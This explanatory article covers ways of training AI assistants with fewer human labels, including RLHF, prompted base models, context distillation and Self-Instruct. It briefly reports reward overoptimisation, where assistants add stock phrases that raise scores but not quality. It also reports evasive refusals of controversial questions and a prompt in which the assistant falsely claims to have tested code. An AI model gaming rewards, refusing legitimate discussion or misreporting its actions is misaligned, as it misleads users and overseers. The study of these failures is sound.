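# Training AI assistants with little or no human feedback: prompting, self-generated data and AI-generated labels

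## What does human feedback do in training an assistant?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that answers requests. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. For the second stage they have usually relied on people, who write example answers and judge which of several answers is best. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to replace much of this human work with carefully written prompts, text that the model itself generates, or judgements from another model. How well these substitutes can do depends on what the human work contributed.

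### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict how a text continues. The most likely continuation of a question may not be an answer. For example, Fortune (2022) wrote that GPT-3, the base model OpenAI then sold access to, might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases.

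*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two similar examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Both outputs are reasonable continuations, since writing assignments often come in lists and questions about code often come from tests. The researchers chose these requests to illustrate the behavior, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

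So the model often has the ability but doesn't use it reliably. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the second stage of training as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. If that is right, people mainly specify the wanted behaviour and contribute little knowledge, so something cheaper than thousands of human judgements might do the same job.

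### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents the InstructGPT pipeline as typical.

Human feedback begins with demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 requests. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the base model's weights to make these answers more probable. After this step, the model mostly responds to a request in the form of an answer.

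Demonstrations are slow to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct answer to imitate. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The second step is therefore to collect preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to the same request is better. OpenAI asked its labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 requests in this dataset produced several times as many labels.

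The labels serve to train a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, r, for any answer. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is the sigmoid of the difference, sigmoid(1), which is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes A's score down and B's up.

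In the third step the fine-tuned model writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody labels anything here: OpenAI used about 31,000 customer requests and no human judgements of the answers. The quantity to be maximised is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

r(answer) − β · log( probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start )

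If training makes an answer ten times as probable, the log ratio is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so with β set at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. The average of this log ratio over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far training has moved a model. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, trains the assistant on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

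### Overoptimisation

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what the labellers want. Overoptimisation is training so hard against a reward model that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a mild case in which assistants trained for too long could add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to most of the hostile prompts.

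Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They needed far more labels than they could reasonably buy from people, so a large reward model played the part of the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller reward models trained on those labels, and the researchers then optimised against the smaller models while watching the score from the large one. That "gold" score first rose and then fell. For the simplest form of optimisation, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

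R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is not the penalty weight above). The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with a slightly different form, which also had a peak.

Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. In these experiments, the drift penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall when models were optimised directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Fresh human labels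 on the model's latest answers help, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Overoptimisation matters for any plan to replace human labels, because a reward model trained on AI labels is also a proxy. It is one step further from human judgement, since its scores approximate a model's judgement, which in turn approximates a person's.

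### What the labels achieved in InstructGPT

Researchers usually report the outcome of such training as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A win rate of 50% means the judge finds the two models equally good.

InstructGPT is the historical evidence for the value of human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). Their labellers preferred the smallest version's answers to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, with a margin of 3 points either way.

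Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline, however, given how a base model responds to a question. A fairer comparison is with GPT-3 given a prompt that contains examples and gets it to follow instructions. Against this prompted GPT-3, the large InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% (±4 points), so prompting alone had closed part of the gap. It also took little effort. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team kept the one that scored best on its reward model. The prompted model did about as well as versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on around a million examples from public collections of language tasks. Fine-tuning on the contractors' demonstrations worked better than the prompt. Reinforcement learning worked better still, with a win rate of about 73% over the model trained only on demonstrations, so the preference labels added something that the demonstrations had not.

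Two features of the test favoured InstructGPT. The main judges were the people whose preferences it had been trained to satisfy, and customers had written the test requests for earlier InstructGPT models. However, a second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and InstructGPT kept its advantage over plain GPT-3 on requests written for GPT-3. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the prompted model on those requests, which already included prompting.

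Human labels are also noisy, because labellers often disagree. Labeller agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same answer, and random choices would give 50%. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the second group 77%. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites 63% for an earlier set of helpfulness labels from Anthropic. When two members of its team labelled 50 comparisons for each of two tasks, they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs but only 60% of the summary pairs. A reward model or an AI labeller that matches a given person's choices 70% of the time may therefore do about as well as another person would.

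### Why developers want fewer human labels

Cost is the plainest reason to replace human labels with AI-generated ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10, against less than one cent for a label from a leading model. Banerjee and colleagues estimate about $1.30 for a human-labelled pair, counting only the labellers' pay, and one to two cents for a pair that models both write and label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, reports paying people much less, between $0.10 and $0.70 a pair, but even $0.10 is at least five times the price of a synthetic pair.

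Human labelling is also slow. The Skywork team completed 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Developers face this delay again whenever they change what they want from the assistant, because the old labels reflect the old instructions. At Anthropic, for example, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions at all. By the time of *Constitutional AI*, the researchers wanted an assistant that explained its objections, but their existing labels still favoured evasive replies. Bai and colleagues suspect this is why the models trained on those labels remained evasive.

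Some answers are too difficult for the people hired to judge them. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, which leaves the hardest requests with the least supervision. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about systems that surpass people at a task, whose behaviour may be too complex for a person to assess. AI labels solve only part of the problem. They help if the labelling model is capable enough and is itself aligned with its developers' intentions, a condition that Bai and colleagues state explicitly.

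The last reason is openness. Tens of thousands of labels in effect define good behaviour, but developers often keep them private. Bai and colleagues argue that publishing them would not help much, because no one can summarise so many separate judgements. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and most comparisons were labelled by only one person. Outsiders can at least read and dispute a page of written principles.

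Replacing human feedback with AI labels also has drawbacks. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, but a bias that the labelling model applies consistently does not. Bai and colleagues add that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have never properly observed.

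### The 2022 conjecture

*Constitutional AI* replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's own judgements under written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. The Anthropic researchers expected that helpfulness and instruction-following could also be achieved without human feedback, "starting from only a pretrained LM and extensive prompting", but left the attempt to future work. Their stated aim was to make human supervision "more efficient, transparent, and targeted", not to remove it.

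The conjecture is easy to misread because human feedback is only one of several things that people supply. People write demonstrations for the model to imitate and rank its answers to produce preference labels. They also write the requests it practises on and the principles or instructions that define a good answer, and they evaluate the finished assistant. A developer can cut any one of these and keep the rest, as the two projects of 2022 illustrate.

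| Human input | InstructGPT | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Answers to about 13,000 requests | A small number of worked examples inside prompts |
| Preference labels | Rankings for about 33,000 requests | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, none for harmlessness |
| Requests | From customers and labellers | 135,296 ordinary and 42,496 hostile ones from people, with many more from a model |
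| Principles | Researchers' instructions to labellers | Two sets of 16 short principles |
| Evaluation | Training labellers and a second group | More than 18,000 comparisons by crowdworkers |

A claim to have trained an assistant "without human feedback" usually refers to the second row, and sometimes to the first as well. The "extensive prompting" in the conjecture still involves the fourth row, since somebody has to write the prompts. Models have also begun to do some of the evaluation. Banerjee and colleagues used a language model to judge the 2,048 test answers from each assistant they trained. The only human judgments in that evaluation were 100 comparisons that two of the researchers labelled to check the model's judgments.

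## How far can a prompt alone turn a pretrained model into an assistant?

A quickly written prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Other researchers have studied such prompts in more detail and disagree about how close a prompted base model comes to a tuned one. Here, a tuned model is one whose weights developers have changed through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or both.

### How example conversations work

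To make a base model act as an assistant, a developer writes a document in which a person asks for help and an assistant gives good answers, with a label before each turn. The user's request goes at the end, followed by the assistant's label. The model tends to write another good answer in the same style because that is the most likely continuation. It would then write the person's next message too, so the software stops it when the label for the person's turn appears.

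This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from instructions or examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic paper, uses a list of numbers to show that a prompt determines which text the model is continuing, whereas fine-tuning changes its predictions about texts in general. With the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt, a model gives a very high probability to 64. A model fine-tuned on the same list becomes confident about counting but does not learn to begin a new text with 64.

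### The 2021 assistant prompt

Askell and colleagues used a prompt of 14 invented conversations, totalling about 4,600 words. Two team members wrote it without much planning, before the team had built any tests, and nobody optimised it afterwards. The assistant in the conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, but none of the conversations shows it refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The team tried the prompt on base models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters.

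The first test consisted of about 200 comparisons that the researchers wrote themselves, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. Each comparison pairs a better answer with a worse one, and the model passes if it favours the better. The researchers measured this with

log [ P(answer given the request) / P(answer) ]

which is high when the request makes the answer much more probable than it would otherwise be. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The prompt raised the scores further, and its benefit grew with model size. Harmlessness scores rose too, although the prompt contains no refusals, so the models had apparently generalised from the assistant's character. But the models scored highest on honesty, and the same models made things up when people talked to them. Recognising the more honest of two finished answers is evidently easier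 than writing one.

For toxicity, the team took 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic, and used an automatic detector to score the models' continuations. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on the toxic openings the reduction grew with model size, especially at about 12 billion parameters. But the prompted models were also directly asked for a non-toxic completion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the 14 conversations from the effect of that request.

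The prompt's effect depended most clearly on model size in coding. On two sets of Python problems, it made small models significantly worse, probably because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. Here too, the prompted version differed in more than the conversations, since it also had the assistant claim to have already tested the function, which may account for some of the improvement. On a test of predicting words in stories, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every size.

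Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and picked the more helpful and honest answer, in about 6,000 comparisons. Their preference for larger models rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. The 13-billion-parameter model won 66% of its comparisons with the 3-billion model, but the 52-billion model won only 55% against the 13-billion one. Askell and colleagues do not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They attribute the result to the crowdworkers, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. If this explanation is right, this is an early case in which crowdworkers could not reliably tell models of different ability apart.

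These comparisons do not measure the benefit of the prompt, because every model had one. A base model without a prompt would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. The closest thing to a control is a shorter prompt with a single conversation, which won 44% of comparisons against the full prompt at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion. Most of the effect that raters could notice therefore came from the first conversation.

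### Does tuning mainly change style?

LIMA (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and obtained a strong assistant. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing a tuned model's choice of tokens with that of its base model. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a model writes one at a time by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The tuned model answered a request, always using its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position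 unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the positions in the tuned Llama-2-7B's answers were unshifted, and another 14.5% were marginal. (Llama-2-7B is an openly released Meta model with 7 billion parameters.) In three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens had shifted. Many of the shifted tokens were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which set the tone of an answer or introduce a refusal. Words that carried facts mostly stayed the same, and the differences shrank as the answer went on.

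This is good evidence that the facts in the answers came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that tuning matters little. The base model always saw the tuned model's answer up to that point, so it never had to begin an answer or recover from its own mistakes. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer, for example when it opens with "Sorry" instead of the first step of some instructions. The tuned Llama-2-7B wrote about 247 words per answer, so a shift in 7.8% of positions means about 20 changed tokens per answer.

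The researchers then tried to get the same style from a prompt called URIAL, which contains a paragraph of rules and three worked examples, 671 words in total. The examples concern renewable energy, a detective questioning a suspect, and a user who wants to torture a friend who stole his money. The answer to the third is a refusal, which the 2021 prompt lacked. The other two answers open with a greeting, set out numbered points and end with a friendly closing. Lin and colleagues copied this structure from assistants such as ChatGPT, which they presume acquired it from human feedback. Some human preferences thus entered through the prompt, even though nobody labelled anything for URIAL.

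Other language models did nearly all the scoring. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 hostile requests for safety. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the company's tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also beat Meta's tuned version, by 4.74 to 4.67. On the weaker Llama-2-7B, the tuned version stayed ahead by 4.47 to 4.33. The careful styling of URIAL's examples made a large difference to that base model, which scored only 2.90 with a simple template and 3.18 with examples in a plain style.

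People compared answers to a sample of 100 requests and mostly saw no difference. For Mistral-7B, they called 71.1% of the pairs ties, preferred URIAL in 20.0% and the tuned model in 8.9%. This suggests that URIAL matched the tuned model on these requests, with a slight advantage. The scoring also suited URIAL because it rewarded clear structure and an engaging tone, which the examples had been written to demonstrate. Lin and colleagues advise against replacing tuning everywhere and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need it.

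### The same prompt on more models

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the URIAL prompt on a wider range of base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use. They used MT-Bench, a standard test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

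| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
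| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, the prompt beat tuning for only two models, Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues had reported their wins on the same two. In both papers, the tuned Llama-2-7B also beat the prompted one, so the results agree on every model the papers share, at least for single questions.

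The gap between prompted base models and tuned models widened with newer releases. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-answer score rose by 0.10 for the prompted base model and by 1.59 for the tuned model. Between the two versions of Mistral-7B, the prompted score fell by 0.50 and the tuned score rose by 0.75. This is probably because developers got better at tuning, although the base models also changed. URIAL's early success may therefore be due as much to relatively weak official tuning in 2023 as to prompting.

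Zhao and colleagues also found that the settings for choosing tokens accounted for part of URIAL's performance. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling hurt the base model much more than the tuned one. Tuning thus seems to make good answers probable enough that a model still produces them under less favourable settings.

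The content of the examples mattered too. When the researchers kept URIAL's three answers but removed the questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83, almost the same as its 6.95 with the full examples, which fits the idea that the model mainly copies a style. But when they paired the answers with the wrong questions, the score dropped to 5.69 with three examples and 2.13 with six. Mismatched answers did less damage when they came from the same subject as the question, such as a coding answer under a different coding question. The rules at the start of the prompt made no clear difference.

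### More examples, better examples and longer conversations

Modern models can read much longer prompts, so Zhao and colleagues added examples from a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs built with the help of GPT-4-Turbo. Scores on first answers stopped rising once the prompt held between 10 and 30 examples.

Choosing examples carefully worked better than simply adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and a fifth and sixth example raised it to 7.81, below the tuned model's 8.27. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the fourth example raised the score from 7.00 to 7.52, and further ones did not help. These gains are probably overstated because the researchers used MT-Bench itself to select the examples. On a separate set of 805 requests, the fourth example raised Llama's win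 rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

The prompt's main weakness was follow-up questions. Lin and colleagues had shown one successful multi-turn conversation, but in the larger test the prompted GPT-4 fell from 7.96 on first answers to 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned GPT-4 scored about the same on both. Adding more single-question examples made follow-up answers worse, presumably because the model imitated isolated answers. Two-turn examples partly fixed this. With the best arrangement, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 5.31 to 6.71 on follow-ups, compared with 7.73 for the tuned model.

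Comparing prompted base models with official tuned models is somewhat unfair to prompting, since the tuned models have had far more data. Zhao and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned base models on the same examples that they put into prompts. For first answers from Mistral-7B v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning did equally well up to about 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning always gave better answers to follow-up questions, even though its examples, like those in the prompts, contained only single questions. A developer who has a few dozen good examples and whose users ask one question at a time loses little by prompting instead of fine-tuning.

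### Retrieving examples for each request

URIAL uses the same examples for every request. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) instead used a search program to pick examples similar to each request. The program searched 9,716 requests written by volunteers, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and placed about nine of the closest matches in the prompt.

Han tested this on 300 requests, using GPT-4 to compare the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an earlier instruction-following OpenAI model. The base version of Llama-2-13B won 11.4% of comparisons with no examples in its prompt and 78.4% with retrieved ones. Random examples from the same collection gave 62.9%, so most of the gain came from having examples and less from their relevance. Meta's tuned version of the same model reached 84.1%. A 13-billion-parameter model from the previous Llama generation, fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples,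 reached 76.9%.

Lin and colleagues found retrieval less useful. With a collection of 800,000 pairs, it gave Llama-2-7B an average score of 3.72, against 4.33 for URIAL's fixed examples. More than half of that difference came from safety, where retrieval scored only 2.17. With retrieval, the safety of an answer depends partly on which examples the search finds. When Han asked for a brutal insult with swearing, both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter models sometimes declined politely and sometimes abused the user. The retrieved examples included both refusals and ordinary answers, and Han suspects that the model sometimes followed one kind and sometimes the other.

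### What a prompt cannot supply

A prompt draws on behaviour that the base model already has. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompted model may only imitate some mixture of its training texts, and so never do better than them. Lin and colleagues' results show a milder version of this limit, since URIAL brought open models close to OpenAI's on everyday subjects but left them weak at coding and mathematics.

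Honesty is a separate problem. A model that continues a conversation with a modest, careful assistant will sound modest and careful, but it may lack accurate information about what it can do. Askell and colleagues give the example of an assistant that implies it can book a flight. A prompt alone is unlikely to fix this. In their experiment, they gave the same 14 conversations to models of very different sizes, and no single set of conversations could describe the abilities of all of them. In the coding prompt, the assistant claimed to have run a test that never happened, so the prompt itself contained a false statement about the model's own actions.

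On every request, a prompt also takes up some of the limited number of tokens a model can read at once. The 4,600-word prompt filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens available to the 2021 models, while URIAL's uses only 1,011 tokens. A server can store the computation for a fixed prompt and reuse it, but it can't do this for retrieved examples, which change with each request. Context distillation removes the need for the prompt by training the model to behave as if the prompt were there.

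### Base models of 2025 and 2026

Recent base models still do badly when a developer simply sends them requests. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out tuning by themselves, uses four small base models from 2025. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that on this benchmark the base models averaged 1.3% on creative writing, while their official tuned versions averaged 70.2%. In medical conversations, the figures were 9.5% and 43.3%. On difficult four-option science questions, the base models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must often have failed to answer in the required form.

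These scores are a lower bound on what a good prompt could do. *ANDES* (2026), which lists the same base scores for one of the four models, describes them as zero-shot, meaning the model saw no examples. PostTrainBench also wraps every request in a chat template, the set of markers that separates turns for a tuned model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that one of these base models, Qwen3-1.7B, produces gibberish when it receives such markers. The paper suggests a prompt with examples as a cleaner comparison but does not test one. PostTrainBench lists baselines with examples separately.

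Results on narrower tasks are mixed. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) put 32 retrieved examples into prompts for recognising illicit advertising, and the tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen still beat the base versions. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), base models beat tuned ones in most categories of a medical calculation test, which gave each model 20 attempts at a question and counted a success if any of them was right. A base model can do well on this measure even if it answers correctly only occasionally, but the user of an assistant normally gets one answer.

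*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) refines the claim that tuning changes mainly style. It separates the superficial part of what tuning adds and gives only that part to a base model. This was enough for safety and for reducing toxic language, but the model still fell short of the tuned one in mathematics and on a test of common misconceptions.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information it takes to make a model good at a task. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

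C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The definition puts prompts, training examples and small weight changes on one scale, because a program may contain any of them. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers report the shortest they found. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and on base models from 2025, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some of them. Reaching a base model's best scores typically took megabytes or even gigabytes, while tuned models reached the same scores with far shorter programs. URIAL's prompt is about four kilobytes. These results suggest that the ability is largely present before tuning, in line with the hypothesis, but a short prompt may reach only part of it.

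Zhao and colleagues' comparison remains the most detailed test of an example prompt against official tuning, but its newest models date from 2024. Tuning did clearly better in conversations and with the stronger models, while prompting was competitive with few examples and standalone questions. A good result from a newer base model would be harder to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that developers of recent base models may have trained them on the output of other language models. A base model trained on many chatbot transcripts may already be able to answer like an assistant, partly because of the work of the people who trained those chatbots.

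## Can a model be trained on its own prompted answers?

A developer can use a prompt to generate answers from a model, then train the model on those answers so that it responds the same way without the prompt. The developer then doesn't have to send the prompt with every request, and nobody has to write or label the training answers.

### Context distillation

Askell and colleagues introduced the simplest version, context distillation, alongside their prompt of 14 conversations. Distillation usually means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines it. Here the stronger model is the same model with a prompt in front of it. Training minimises

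L(θ) = KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is a piece of text, p₀ is the original model with its weights fixed, and p_θ is the model in training, which never sees C. The KL divergence measures how far the unprompted model's predictions are from the prompted model's.

Suppose that only two tokens can come next after a user's question. The first begins an answer and the second begins another question. The prompted model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the model in training still gives 0.5 to each. The loss at this position is

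0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats

When the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is about 0.03 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). It reaches zero only at 0.8 and 0.2. The model therefore learns the prompted model's whole distribution, including its 20% chance of starting another question.

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself is simpler than context distillation, but it teaches something different. In the counting example, context distillation would teach a model to begin a new text with 64, while fine-tuning on the numbers 1 to 63 would not. Similarly, distillation teaches a model to write the conversation that would follow the 14 in the prompt, while fine-tuning teaches it to write those 14. A large model may also memorise such a small set of conversations. Distillation avoids this because X can come from any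 amount of other text.

Askell and colleagues placed the prompt before each of thousands of text samples, half of them ordinary pretraining text and half questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over these samples and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position, grouping all other tokens into one category. Then they trained models of every size, including the 52-billion-parameter model itself, to match the stored probabilities. The smaller models therefore learned from the largest model's predictions rather than their own.

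Distillation preserved most of the prompt's benefit. In the larger models, it reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did. On Askell and colleagues' own comparisons, it worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt, although much of that advantage disappeared when they added two short conversations at test time. Crowdworkers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence of a small loss.

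Anthropic kept context distillation in its first RLHF assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The Stack Exchange half of the distillation data used top-rated answers, so users' votes influenced what the model saw. By the time of *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues had dropped context distillation and started reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. They had seen little benefit from it because reinforcement learning improved the assistant so much more.

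*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), which proposes a rival method, objects that the distilled model can't in theory do better than the prompted one, and that matching the prompted model's probabilities may make the output less varied. The first objection follows from the loss, which is lowest when the two models agree. A developer can avoid this limit by sampling complete answers from the prompted model and discarding the poor ones. For example, if 60% of the answers are good and a filter keeps 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, about 82% of the training data will be good. The result depends on how well the filter can tell good answers from bad ones.

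### Self-Instruct

Training an assistant also requires varied requests. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the base model write these as well. They started with 175 tasks that they and their lab colleagues had written. Each task had an instruction and one example of a correct output, with an input if the task needed one.

GPT-3 wrote each new instruction by continuing a list of eight existing ones, six from people and two that it had produced earlier. It was then given a prompt with 31 examples and asked whether the new task was a classification task, one with a small set of possible answers. For other tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input and then the output. For classification tasks, it wrote the possible answers first and then an input to fit each one, because writing the inputs first produced mostly inputs with the same answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors,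 for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.

Simple rules then filtered the results, but none of them checked whether an answer was right. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Other rules removed duplicates, tasks about images, and cases where the same input had different outputs.

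The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct. The instruction, input and output were all valid in 54% of cases.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless improved GPT-3 by fine-tuning it on this data. On 119 language tasks it had not trained on, its average ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early InstructGPT model, text-davinci-001, scored 40.8. Some of the improvement must come from format alone, since plain GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop at the right point.

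The second test was closer to ordinary use. The researchers wrote 252 new instructions for tasks such as email and programming, and graded the answers themselves. Counting answers with minor errors as acceptable, the self-trained model came 5 percentage points behind text-davinci-001. This is a strong result for 175 seed tasks, but Wang and colleagues describe text-davinci-001 as fine-tuned on human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Self-Instruct had therefore nearly matched the first step of the InstructGPT procedure, but later InstructGPT models were better.

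Adding data beyond about 16,000 instructions brought little improvement, but better answers still helped. Keeping the same requests but replacing GPT-3's answers with text-davinci-003's improved the fine-tuned model by 10 percentage points. Many later projects also trained on a stronger model's answers. This saves them labelling costs, but they still depend indirectly on the human feedback used to train the stronger model.

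### Self-Align and Dromedary

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to get better answers without a stronger model. Their method, Self-Align, has the base model consult written principles before it answers. They applied it to LLaMA-65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, and called the resulting assistant Dromedary.

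The first of its four stages produces requests. Sun and colleagues used the 175 Self-Instruct tasks and added 20 prompts about types of question a model is likely to get wrong, such as those that need legal expertise or knowledge of future events. For each type, the model proposed topics and then wrote questions about them. The stage produced 267,597 general requests and 99,121 difficult ones.

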